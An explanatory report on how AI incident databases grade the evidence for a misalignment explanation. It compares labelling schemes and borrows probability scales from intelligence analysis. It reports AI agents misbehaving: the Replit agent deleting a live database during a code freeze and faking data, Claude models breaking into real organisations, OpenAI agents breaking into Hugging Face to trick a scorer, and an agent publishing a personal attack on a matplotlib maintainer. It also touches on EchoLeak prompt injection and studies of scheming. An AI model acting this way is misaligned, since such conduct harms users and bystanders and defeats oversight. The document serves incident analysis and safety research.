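# Grading how strongly the evidence supports a misalignment explanation of an AI incident

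## What a cause attribution claims, and why it is often uncertain

Artificial intelligence (AI) incident databases are public collections of records about events in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused harm, or acted against its instructions. Besides the date, the parties and the damage, many of these incident records include a cause attribution, which explains why the event happened. Misalignment, where the system's own aims or dispositions conflict with what its developer or user intended, is among the hardest causes to establish from outside.

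In July 2025, an AI coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the running system. A record-keeper who knows the case from the news must decide what to write under "cause", and the existing answers for this and similar incidents differ. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, classification software filed the deletion under "Lack of capability or robustness". The AI-generated text in *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), from the monitor run by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the cause as "malfunction and misuse". For a similar deletion nine months later, the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) points to the agent's "autonomous decision". In *Prioritization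 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant attributed a database incident to an AI system pursuing its own goal, reasoning that it was "still an AI goal" because the agent was working through a subtask in a checklist it had created.

### Who writes the record, and from what

Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 750 incidents in it, documented in over 3,000 third-party reports. These draw on public material, mostly press articles, along with legal allegations and company disclosures. The editors' working definition covers "alleged" harm, so an event can enter the database before anyone has confirmed it. The OECD monitor instead uses software to collect and classify news stories.

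Relying on the press skews which events get recorded. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that news-sourced databases capture only a fraction of AI harms and over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. It also weakens the cause field in particular, because reporters seldom have access to the system either. Five press reports support the Replit record. Fortune's (2025) coverage of the same event drew on the customer's social media posts and the agent's replies when questioned.

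### One deletion, four candidate causes

Misalignment is behaviour that comes from aims or dispositions at odds with what the developer or user intended. In a malfunction, the system pursues the intended aim but fails because of limited ability, poor information or faulty software. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of the system to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes much the same distinctions, with "mistakes" in place of malfunction.

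A faulty set-up is an error in the environment people built for the system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a clear example. The company told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access and asked them to break into a fictional target, but a misconfiguration left a live connection open. The models broke into the systems of real organisations.

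Suppose the only evidence is one log line showing the command that erased the database. The agent may have misread the freeze or mistaken the live database for a test copy, which would be malfunction. It may have registered the freeze and gone ahead because it put finishing the job above the instruction, which would be misalignment. Somebody may have planted the command in a document that the agent read, a form of misuse known as prompt injection. Or the platform may have given the agent write access to live data that it never needed. Each of these is a rival explanation for the others, meaning another cause that would account for the same observed behaviour. These causes can also combine, since excessive permissions make a deletion possible whatever the agent's reason for attempting it. Shah and colleagues likewise say that their risk areas are not mutually exclusive.

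The command an agent runs is not enough to identify the cause, because different causes can produce the same command. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is given the task of fixing a storage overflow and erases the production database. The agent is still pursuing the authorised objective, but one action has gone beyond what that objective permits. The paper contrasts such overreach with a change of objective, using a shopping agent that has a weekly grocery budget and buys an expensive blender. The agent may still be doing the groceries and have made one out-of-bounds purchase, or it may have replaced that objective with general shopping, and the receipt would be the same either way. One of the paper's authors also reviewed all 45 attack tasks in two security benchmarks and, for each one, constructed a routine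 situation in which a legitimate user would want the same action.

### Four claims inside one attribution

The sentence "the agent deleted the database because it was misaligned" bundles four claims, and each can be true or doubtful:

1. *Occurrence*: the event happened.
2. *Autonomy*: an AI system did it without a human directing it.
3. *Contravention*: the act went against what the developer or user intended.
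4. *Disposition*: the reason was a misaligned aim or disposition.

A screenshot or the owner's confirmation is evidence that the incident happened. Session logs are evidence that the AI acted on its own, though a planted instruction would mean that the act originated with a human.

Judging whether an AI contravened people's intentions requires knowing what they wanted, but Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that an "intention" may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. If nobody established the intention independently of the outcome, almost any harm can pass as "unintended" afterwards, and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. Großmann compares this with negligence law, where courts judge an act by what was knowable at the time. A code freeze is useful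 evidence because somebody stated the prohibition in advance.

None of it reaches disposition. An aligned system can do harm by accident, as Großmann observes, and a misaligned one may do none. The arithmetic makes the gap plain. The probability of the whole attribution is a product, in which each claim is conditional on the ones before it:

P(attribution) = P(occurrence) × P(autonomy | occurrence) × P(contravention | occurrence, autonomy) × P(disposition | occurrence, autonomy, contravention)

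With invented but plausible probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, the product is about 0.25. If investigators became certain about occurrence and autonomy, the first two values would become 1 and the product would rise only to 0.27. Proof that the agent issued the command barely changes the product, because a malfunctioning agent would be about as likely to issue it as a misaligned one. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under that explanation.

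Transcripts are better evidence than news stories, but they can still leave the cause of an incident uncertain. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched posts on the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems acting covertly or against their users' intentions, and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. They caution that a transcript can show that a behaviour occurred but cannot, on its own, establish the mechanism that produced it. An agent that deletes files without being asked may be pursuing a conflicting objective, or it may have misunderstood or failed to recall its instructions. They acknowledge that limits of capability may better explain even the most damaging cases in their collection, the database deletions and an infrastructure outage. They also expect misunderstanding to become a less plausible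 explanation for some behaviours as models improve. A record-keeper therefore cannot assume that the odds of each explanation that seemed right for the coding agents of 2025 also apply to a much stronger model.

### Doubt about the facts and doubt about the word

So far the doubt has been about evidence, because nobody outside knows what happened inside the system. There can also be doubt about definitions. Two people can agree on every fact of an event and still disagree on whether it counts as "misalignment", and more logs will not settle that disagreement.

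Anthropic, for example, first viewed the incidents in its security exercises as closer to an operational failure. In a fuller assessment in September 2026, it reported "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and classed this as misalignment. It also found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

Whether that is misalignment depends on the definition. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several from the philosophical literature. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales apply the word to goals that are undesirable from a human perspective. Anthropic had assigned the models their goal, so on a narrow reading of this definition they were not misaligned. Joe Carlsmith applies the word to unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives, which might include recklessness if the objectives give too little weight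 to harming outsiders. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) easily covers recklessness, since it requires only a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society.

Shah and colleagues require that the system "knowingly" cause harm against the developer's intent, but a footnote broadens "knowingly" to include instinctive biases and models that learned in training to regard a harmful action as good.

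Sources also differ on how misalignment relates to malfunction. *The Shadow Self* (2026) separates the two, treating malfunction as unintentional failure and misalignment as a product of the agent's internal preferences or latent objectives. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats misalignment as a type of malfunction, alongside "pure malfunction", so calling an incident a "malfunction" in its sense does not rule out misalignment. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) defines misalignment much more broadly, as a mismatch between the traits a system showed and the traits workers prefer for the task, such as being imaginative where they wanted it practical. By that definition, 179 of 214 workplace incidents involved misalignment, but many of them could be ordinary malfunctions under a narrower one.

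This limits what a certainty field can do. A likelihood grade states how probable it is that the proposed cause is the true one, and a confidence level states how good and how complete the evidence behind that grade is. Both express only evidential doubt. A record-keeper might have complete evidence that an agent saw the freeze, understood it, and deleted the database anyway to finish its assigned job. "Low confidence" would then be false, since nothing about the event is in question, but readers could not interpret "high confidence" without knowing whether recklessness counted as misalignment.

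The record therefore has to include a definition of misalignment detailed enough to decide the disputed cases. The definition should cover whose intention matters, whether a disposition is enough without a separate goal, whether the system must have known what it was doing, and whether "misalignment" and "malfunction" exclude each other. If two databases differ on these points, their totals cannot be added together, even if the records in both are graded correctly.

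### What outsiders usually lack

Investigators can at least reduce evidential doubt by gathering more information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what information they would need, using a method drawn from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It sorts causes into system factors (training, standing instructions, surrounding software), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the incoming information) and cognitive errors (failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly). The table lists the main kinds of information the paper identifies, with questions about an incident that each could help answer.

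| Information | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Activity logs: prompts, outside content, actions, timestamps | What did the agent do, in what order, and did a person or a planted text ask for it? |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and logs of the surrounding software | Did the developer's own instructions steer the agent, or did the software hide an error message from it? |
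| Chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before or between its actions) | Did the agent register the prohibition, and what reasons did it write down? |
| Exact model and system version, with change logs | Did a recent update introduce the behaviour? |
| Tool records: permissions, state, errors | Did the agent have more access than it needed, or no view of what its command did? |
| Access to the model with the original settings | Does the behaviour recur when investigators reconstruct the event? |

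The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor do not collect these items. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the resulting uncertainty with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. From the public advisories, they could say only that the assistant may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or may have recognized them and complied anyway. The first is a malfunction, while the second would at least raise the question of the model's disposition. Their category of "cognitive error" covers both misreading a request and taking up an undesirable task, so assigning an incident to it does not establish whether the cause was malfunction or misalignment.

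Some of the missing information exists in a company's files, and the rest cannot be recovered. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are "unavailable" to the editor from facts that are "unattainable" for anyone, for example because a log never captured them or somebody destroyed it. Unavailable facts become unattainable when companies delete records under their retention rules. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing. Legal reporting duties add little to the public record. According to Mengesha and colleagues, reports of serious incidents under the European Union's AI Act go to authorities that have no mandate to share them publicly, and California's law covers only a handful of frontier developers and requires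 no public disclosure.

Even a developer with all the relevant information can fail to find the cause. After an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company could say only that several changes, each beneficial on its own, "may have played a part" in combination. Paeth and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to the idea of causation. To say that a system's behaviour caused a harm is to claim that the harm would not have occurred without it, and nobody can observe that other course of events. Nor can anyone observe whether an agent with different dispositions would have left the database alone. The closest substitute is resampling, which means re-running the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often with the text edited, to see whether its behaviour changes. An investigator needs the transcript, the exact model version and permission to run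 it.

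## How existing AI incident collections record certainty

Several AI incident collections have a field for confidence, but they differ in what the field covers, who or what fills it in, and the rule used. "High confidence" can mean that the event took place, that an AI system acted without human direction, that someone's explanation is right, or only that the press reports were detailed enough to classify.

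The AI Incident Database accepts taxonomies, which are sets of labels for its records, from different contributors. Its *List of taxonomies* names three in use. One concerns goals, methods and failures, and the other two come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

### "Known" and "potential" causes

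The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) deals most directly with technical causes. Annotators label what the system was for, what technology it used and which technical failures led to the harm, and they mark each label "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a "known" failure as one that "almost certainly" contributed to the incident, and a "potential" failure as one that "probably" did. Annotators support each label with a snippet of text from an incident report and can add comments explaining their choice.

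Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* works through a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post that said "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook's software had translated into Hebrew as "attack them". One press passage mentions Facebook's move to neural machine translation, and another notes that the many dialects of Arabic make it hard to translate. The annotator also looks up similar incidents, here two other translation failures, and draws on what specialists know about such systems. The annotator then assigns two failure causes, "distributional bias" (roughly, skewed training data) and "limited training data". None of the passages in the example describes the data Facebook trained its system on.

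Pittaras and McGregor want annotators to choose between "known" and "potential" using everything they have gathered, including earlier labels on similar incidents. The grade therefore expresses an annotator's overall belief, which is appropriate because the taxonomy exists to supply expert judgement where press reports lack technical detail. But anyone who counts the labels to learn how common a failure is will partly be counting analogies to earlier incidents. The snippet helps a reader check the label, but nobody grades the snippet, so a company's own technical account and a reporter's guess could both support "known".

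Even the lowest grade on the scale requires fairly high confidence. In an early exercise on 41 incidents, annotators marked 48.68% of their labels "known" and 51.32% "potential", the lowest grade. A cause with a one-in-three chance of being right falls below the scale, even if it is the most likely of four candidates. Annotators also don't have to choose between causes. They entered an average of 3.78 technical failures per incident, and several can be "known" at once because a failure need only have contributed. This suits a mistranslation with many contributing weaknesses better than a deleted database where the question is whether the agent misunderstood an instruction or disregarded it.

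Pittaras and McGregor propose treating disagreement between annotators as a sign that a system is opaque and its failures hard to diagnose. They also plan to show new annotators the existing labels, which would make later agreement less informative.

### "Maybe", "unsure" and "unclear"

Annotators using CSET's harm taxonomy decide whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the adverse outcome, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. They answer "yes" only if the technology was involved, its behaviour links directly to the harm, and the harm might not have happened if the technology had acted differently. If the link is unclear, they record that doubt by answering "maybe" instead of "yes" or "no".

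The rule for discrimination is stricter, and annotators may answer "yes" only if there is clear evidence that somebody was treated differently because of a protected characteristic such as age or religion. If accounts conflict, annotators should answer "unsure", and they may not infer discrimination "based on expectation alone". In the GMF taxonomy, by contrast, annotators may apply a label because similar cases lead them to expect it.

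Two CSET annotators classify each incident independently. Colleagues then review the results, and a random selection gets a further quality check. By 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET labels. Double annotation shows whether two careful readers reach the same answer from the same articles, but both can make the same mistake if the articles repeat a company's mistaken explanation.

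Another weakness of "maybe" as a grade is that it covers both evenly balanced evidence and a lack of evidence. For example, annotators answer "maybe" to whether anyone had deployed or sold the system when there is too little information and also when the system's use is unclear. A causal link that investigators had studied for months and judged as likely as not would get the same grade as one that nobody had examined.

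The causal question covers only the technology's contribution to the harm. For the Replit deletion, the answer could be "yes" whether the agent misread the code freeze or ignored it. CSET's question about intent covers whether people developed or deployed the system to do harm, not the system's own dispositions. An older field in the AI Incident Database, "Probable level of intent", offered "accident", "deliberate or expected" and "unclear", and annotators chose "unclear" for 24 of 100 incidents.

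The MIT taxonomy also has an "Intent" field, which records whether a risk "is presented as" an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, with "Other" for cases where the intent is not clearly specified. One count of incidents in the AI Incident Database showed 560 unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 "Other", or about 1%. News reports seldom establish intent often enough to leave so few cases unclear. The wording of the definition probably explains much of the low figure, because a reporter can present an event as accidental without knowing that it was.

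### What the automated collections grade

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that applies the MIT labels using a large language model. The model reads the AI Incident Database's reports, classifies each incident and writes a short justification for every decision. The tool also produces a "confidence" rating, based on whether the reports contain enough information for a reliable classification.

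That is close to a confidence level as defined earlier, but a single rating covers the analysis of the whole incident. It cannot show when the harm classification deserves more confidence than the cause, for example when reports describe the injuries in detail but give no information about the mechanism.

An earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* displayed this assessment beside each incident. MIT's description of the incident view mentions a list of "possible causes identified by the model", with no grade for each. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) covers five taxonomies, including one for causes, and does not mention the confidence rating. The causal taxonomy records which stage of the AI lifecycle the harm stems from and whether it was intentional, so it would not separate misalignment from malfunction even if it were graded.

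The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that software labels each news article about an event as describing an incident or a hazard (a situation that could lead to harm), and that the event takes the most common label. This label doesn't show how much the article labels disagreed, which a certainty field could record. The method also counts each article separately, though several may be rewrites of the same news agency story. A language model then adds details such as a title, a summary, the type and severity of harm, the people affected and the country. None of the fields listed in the document grades the certainty of a cause.

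### Grading the source of an event

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) required evidence for every entry in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They wanted a collection about AI agents, systems that act through software tools and permissions, and found that the general databases did not consistently require details such as the agent's role or degree of autonomy. They searched 17 kinds of source, including existing databases, security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026.

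Every record in the registry needs a source page that the curators could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation establishing the event or the demonstrated vulnerability. The curators quarantined another 52 leads that lacked this support and excluded them from all statistics. They preferred an original source, such as the vendor, the researcher, a court or a regulator. Where they could not obtain one, a secondary report could support a record at "medium" confidence. The registry has 457 "high" records and 30 "medium" ones.

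The kind of source limits the grade, which is a useful precedent, but the grade concerns the event rather than its cause. Kumar and colleagues caution that a quotation shows that a source made a claim but doesn't validate every detail of it. A developer's blog post might earn a "high" because it is the original account, even though its explanation of the agent's behaviour is untested. The field therefore doesn't show that the causes of the 457 are well established.

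The registry records autonomy separately. Its curators note whether the agent acted, the AI was the target, a person acted on the AI's output, or someone only elicited a response. They flagged this judgement as debatable in 113 records. The flag is yes or no, so it doesn't distinguish slight doubt from serious doubt, but it does limit the doubt to this one judgement rather than the whole record.

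The curators also record missing information explicitly. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources did not report how safeguards had performed, so the curators entered "unknown" instead of assuming that no safeguard existed. Tool access is marked "unknown" in all 487. A future investigator can use these entries to decide what to ask the developer for.

The registry is less specific about causes. Its "safety failure" class, with 92 records, covers events in which no adversary supplied a trigger. This excludes misuse by an attacker but groups malfunction, misalignment and faulty set-ups together. The registry classifies the Replit agent as "semi-autonomous" because it issued several consequential commands without separate approval during a coding task that the user had delegated. That label describes the authority the agent exercised, which either a confused or a misaligned agent could have exercised.

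The registry's closest label to misalignment is "Rogue Agents", one of ten mechanisms it borrows from the security organisation OWASP. The label covers agents that behave harmfully or deceptively, and has no likelihood grade. A record can have several of the ten labels, and in 175 records automatic rules alone assigned them.

One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person who could see those labels checked every record, so Kumar and colleagues do not present the check as independent annotation. The check can catch errors and omissions, but it protects less well than CSET's procedure against the second reader accepting the first reader's view.

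### A single score for posts on X

In a study published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, Shaffer Shane and colleagues used posts on X to look for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also collected "scheming-related" behaviour, which shows either misalignment or covertness but not both. Their definition of misalignment is broad enough to include a single action that departs from what the user wanted.

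They began with 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, told to keep borderline cases, narrowed these to 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. Merging reports of the same event reduced the 895 posts scoring 5 or more to the 698 incidents mentioned earlier. Events that the model classed as experiments did not count.

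The rubric changes its subject on the way up, as this condensed version shows.

| Score | Evidence in the post | Behaviour and rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | None that bears on scheming | Irrelevant, or clearly an error, a misunderstanding or misuse |
| 2 | A claim with no transcript, screenshot or link | Alleged scheming |
| 3 | Some, such as a partial screenshot | Other explanations are at least as plausible |
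| 4 | A screenshot or transcript, perhaps incomplete | Genuinely unusual, but other explanations remain plausible |
| 5 | A clear transcript or screenshot, possibly partial or open to some doubt | Mundane explanations are less plausible than scheming or related behaviour |
| 6 | Strong and credible | Limited in scope or severity |
| 7 | Strong and verifiable | Strategic over several steps, or notably covert |
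| 8 | Strong and direct | More severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert |
| 9 | Unambiguous and verifiable | Serious, clearly strategic and clearly covert |

From 3 to 5, the score depends largely on whether scheming is a better explanation of the behaviour than the alternatives. This is a rough likelihood grade, and few other grading systems make the comparison. Above 6, the score rises only if the behaviour is more serious. An agent that deleted one unimportant file against a clear instruction would tend to stay at 6 even with a perfect log, because the act was minor.

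Shaffer Shane and colleagues created a separate scale for harm, so the damage an incident causes doesn't have to affect the main score. The model also recorded the type of evidence and rated misalignment and covertness separately. An analyst could use those fields to partly separate the factors behind the main score. But the main score, which decides whether an incident enters the collection, still combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the conduct.

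The study has two conflicting rules for scoring posts without evidence. In the rubric, an unsupported claim scores 2. The instructions to the model repeat the rubric but add that a post without a transcript, whether as a screenshot or a shared link, should score 0. Both scores are below the threshold of 5, so the conflict should not affect which posts count, but it makes the meaning of the lowest scores unclear. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also made a rare exception for a report without a transcript, about a coding agent that published malicious packages to NPM, a public library of software components. They accepted the report because it appeared to contain an authentic email exchange with an expert on malicious software.

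Several instructions lower the scores. The model should choose the lower of two scores when uncertain and treat doubtful cases as mundane errors. For a score of 7 or above, it should consider whether a sceptical safety researcher "seeing only this post" would find the incident genuine and noteworthy. This last test bases the score only on what one user chose to publish. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore present the scores as a way to prioritise further investigation, not as an absolute measure of severity or likelihood.

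### Separate grades for who acted and why

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) grades two claims separately. "Actor attribution" is confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions. "Causal-explanation confidence" is confidence in the stated reason, and it can be high only with a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. The paper also records the kind of source and the setting of the incident.

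Their collection contains only 18 incidents, documented between February and September 2026. Each needed an accessible primary source, and they excluded misuse directed by people and events known only through the press. The two authors independently coded every incident and recorded their decisions before resolving disagreements.

Lemieux and Abouzeid's evidence table grades certainty about who acted separately from certainty about why. Of its 16 rows, some of which group several incidents, 13 have a plain "high" for who acted. Only one has a "high" for why, an academic experiment in which pricing agents arrived at inflated prices. On that question, seven rows have "medium" and eight have "low". Developers can often prove from their own logs that a model did something, but Lemieux and Abouzeid treat the developer's account of the reason as a hypothesis until somebody tests it. Anthropic's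 revised account of its security exercises fits this approach, since the company changed its explanation but not its view of which models had acted.

The causal grade is also ambiguous, because it applies to "the stated reason" and an incident may have several. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's investigators thought an agent was trying to cheat by stealing the solutions. METR, an independent evaluation group, found that agents most often joined out of curiosity about how the test was scored, hoping to trick the scorer. OpenAI reported that most of the agents already had the right answer but believed the scorer also required a particular method. Lemieux and Abouzeid enter "medium (contested)" for the incident. A reader cannot tell from that entry whether one of the three explanations is moderately credible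 or all of them are.

### The matplotlib incident: an 8 and two "lows"

In February 2026, an AI agent using an account on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Shambaugh described the episode on his blog on 12 February.

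Shaffer Shane and colleagues found six posts about it and merged them into one incident. It was the only incident to score 8, and none scored 9. Lemieux and Abouzeid rated the same event "low" on both who acted and why. It is the only row in their table with the lowest grade for who acted.

Much of the difference comes from the scales. The X rubric gives higher scores to serious, strategic acts, and a personal attack intended to get code accepted is more serious than most of what users post about their coding assistants. Shaffer Shane and colleagues stress that the agent took several steps, tried to manipulate a person and threatened important software infrastructure. These features can raise a well-documented case from 6 to 8 without new evidence about the cause. They do not count under Lemieux and Abouzeid's definitions, because the seriousness of an act has no bearing on who performed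 it or why.

The score of 8 and the "low" rating for actor attribution also conflict in a way that better labels would not fix. A score of 7 or more requires behaviour that is "clearly not" an error or user-driven misuse, so an 8 implies considerable confidence that nobody ordered the attack, but the "low" rating means that this confidence is missing.

Both teams refer to the agent's anonymous owner, who came forward after the event. Lemieux and Abouzeid give the owner's coming forward as their reason for the low rating. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that the owner also shared the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions), which did not explicitly call for such behaviour. They conclude that strategic misalignment, rather than malicious prompting, appears to be the explanation.

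Neither inference is strong. The prompt counts against only one version of misuse, in which the owner wrote the attack into the standing instructions. The owner could still have ordered the post in a separate message, and would then have had every reason to publish only the harmless text. The appearance of an owner does not in itself make human direction more likely, since somebody sets up every deployed agent, but it does show that a person was in a position to direct this one. The row's only listed source is the victim's account, which can establish that the post appeared and what it said, but not what the owner typed.

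"Low" therefore seems the better grade for the cause. Lemieux and Abouzeid use "low" to mean that the support for an explanation is weak, so misalignment can be graded "low" and still be the likeliest explanation. A reader who sees only the word could easily misread it as meaning that the explanation is improbable.

### What the seven schemes leave out

The table compares the five schemes and the two automated collections on the functions needed to grade a misalignment attribution. The OECD and MIT entries reflect the fields named in their own descriptions.

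| Scheme | Grades a specific cause | Weighs rival explanations | Grades the evidence separately | Evidence limits the causal grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | Yes, from "probably" upwards | Not required | No | No |
| CSET | No, only the technology's link to the harm | No | No | No |
| Agent Incident Registry | No | No | Yes, for the event | No |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Yes, for scheming and related behaviour | Yes, within the score | No, one score covers both | Partly, through the transcript rule |
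| Lemieux and Abouzeid | Yes, for the stated reason | Yes, but without grading each one | Records the source type without grading it | Yes, for "high" only |
| MIT tracker | No | No | In 2025, for the whole incident | No |
| OECD monitor | No | No | No | No |

None of the seven gives both a likelihood grade for misalignment and a separate confidence level for the evidence behind that grade. Without both, a reader cannot tell "probably misalignment, on thin evidence" from "misalignment and malfunction equally likely, after a full investigation". The matplotlib case may fit the first description, which neither an 8 nor a "low" conveys.

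None of the collections divides the likelihood among misalignment, malfunction, misuse and a faulty set-up. Shaffer Shane and colleagues come closest, but their score compares scheming with all other explanations combined. An incident gets the same 3 or 4 whether its score was lowered because the user may have staged it or because the agent may have misunderstood, although different evidence would resolve the two doubts.

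The existing schemes also do not state the highest likelihood of misalignment that a press account, a user's screenshot, a developer's disclosure or an outside investigation can each support. Some set partial limits. The Agent Incident Registry limits what a secondary report can establish about an event, and Lemieux and Abouzeid reserve their highest causal grade for controlled comparisons and independent corroboration.

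## Probability words from intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies have worked for decades on how to grade a judgement separately from the evidence behind it, a problem the incident collections leave open. Much of that work goes back to a misunderstanding over one phrase. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

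Kent and his colleague Max Foster, a lawyer, responded with a chart. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers instead and defined five bands: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%), each with a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points.

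Kent's chart of probability words leaves out "possible". He wanted analysts to use the word only when something important was neither certain nor impossible and they could not estimate the odds, and never to strengthen it with words such as "serious" or "distinct". An incident editor could use "possible misalignment" in the same way, when nobody can rule out misalignment or estimate its probability from the evidence. Kent also disliked "appears", "suggests" and "reportedly", because they let a writer hint at a judgement without making one. Readers of "The agent reportedly ignored the freeze" learn that somebody made the claim, but not whether the editor believes it.

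### The American and British scales

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the current US rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive has seven probability bands and two sets of words for them. The British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick, also has seven bands and appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The table shows each British band beside the nearest American one.

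| US term | US alternative | US range | Nearest UK term and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% |
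| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% |

The directive strongly encourages analysts to use only one set of terms. Anyone who mixes the two sets must add a note saying that the paired terms mean the same thing.

ODNI has amended the directive since 2015 but has not changed the probability table. One amendment, which followed an August 2022 memorandum, concerns the official who handles complaints about biased analysis. Another requires agencies to train their analysts in the standards every year. Directive 203 was still on ODNI's list of *Intelligence Community Directives* in April 2026.

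The American bands touch, so a probability of exactly 20% is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them. Defence Intelligence (2023), the UK defence ministry's intelligence organisation, explains that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. The gaps matter little to analysts who think in steps of five percentage points, because every step except 50% has a British term. "Realistic possibility" stops just below 50%, and "likely" starts at about 55%. The missing term is awkward for AI incidents, where an editor may have good reason to think misalignment and malfunction equally probable. The two scales also label some values differently. For example, a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one.

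Besides likelihood, US analysts may state a confidence level, such as "high confidence". Under the directive, this level depends on the logic and evidence behind the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analysts understand the topic. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to a 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University, this rule arose because senior officials complained that such sentences were confusing. Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance in 2013 on keeping the two apart, and the 2015 directive adopted it.

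An incident editor following the rule would write: "Misalignment is the likely cause (55–80%). Confidence in this judgement is low because the only evidence is screenshots chosen by the user." A database can follow the rule by recording likelihood and confidence in separate fields.

### One likelihood, many possible futures

In one invented incident, a user posts screenshots that show a coding agent acknowledge an instruction to leave a folder alone and then delete the folder. The editor puts the probability of misalignment at 65% but has no session log, so the entry is "likely misalignment, low confidence".

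In the other case, outside investigators have the complete log, the system prompt and the tool records, and have re-run the model many times. In its chain of thought, the agent mentions a code freeze and then describes the live database as a test copy. That could be a real mistake or a pretext, and the re-runs fit both explanations about equally well. The entry for this case is "roughly even chance of misalignment, high confidence".

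The screenshot case has the higher likelihood, but its grade is much less settled. A consistent estimate must equal the average of the estimates that new evidence might lead to, each weighted by the chance of that finding:

P(misalignment) = Σ P(finding) × P(misalignment | finding)

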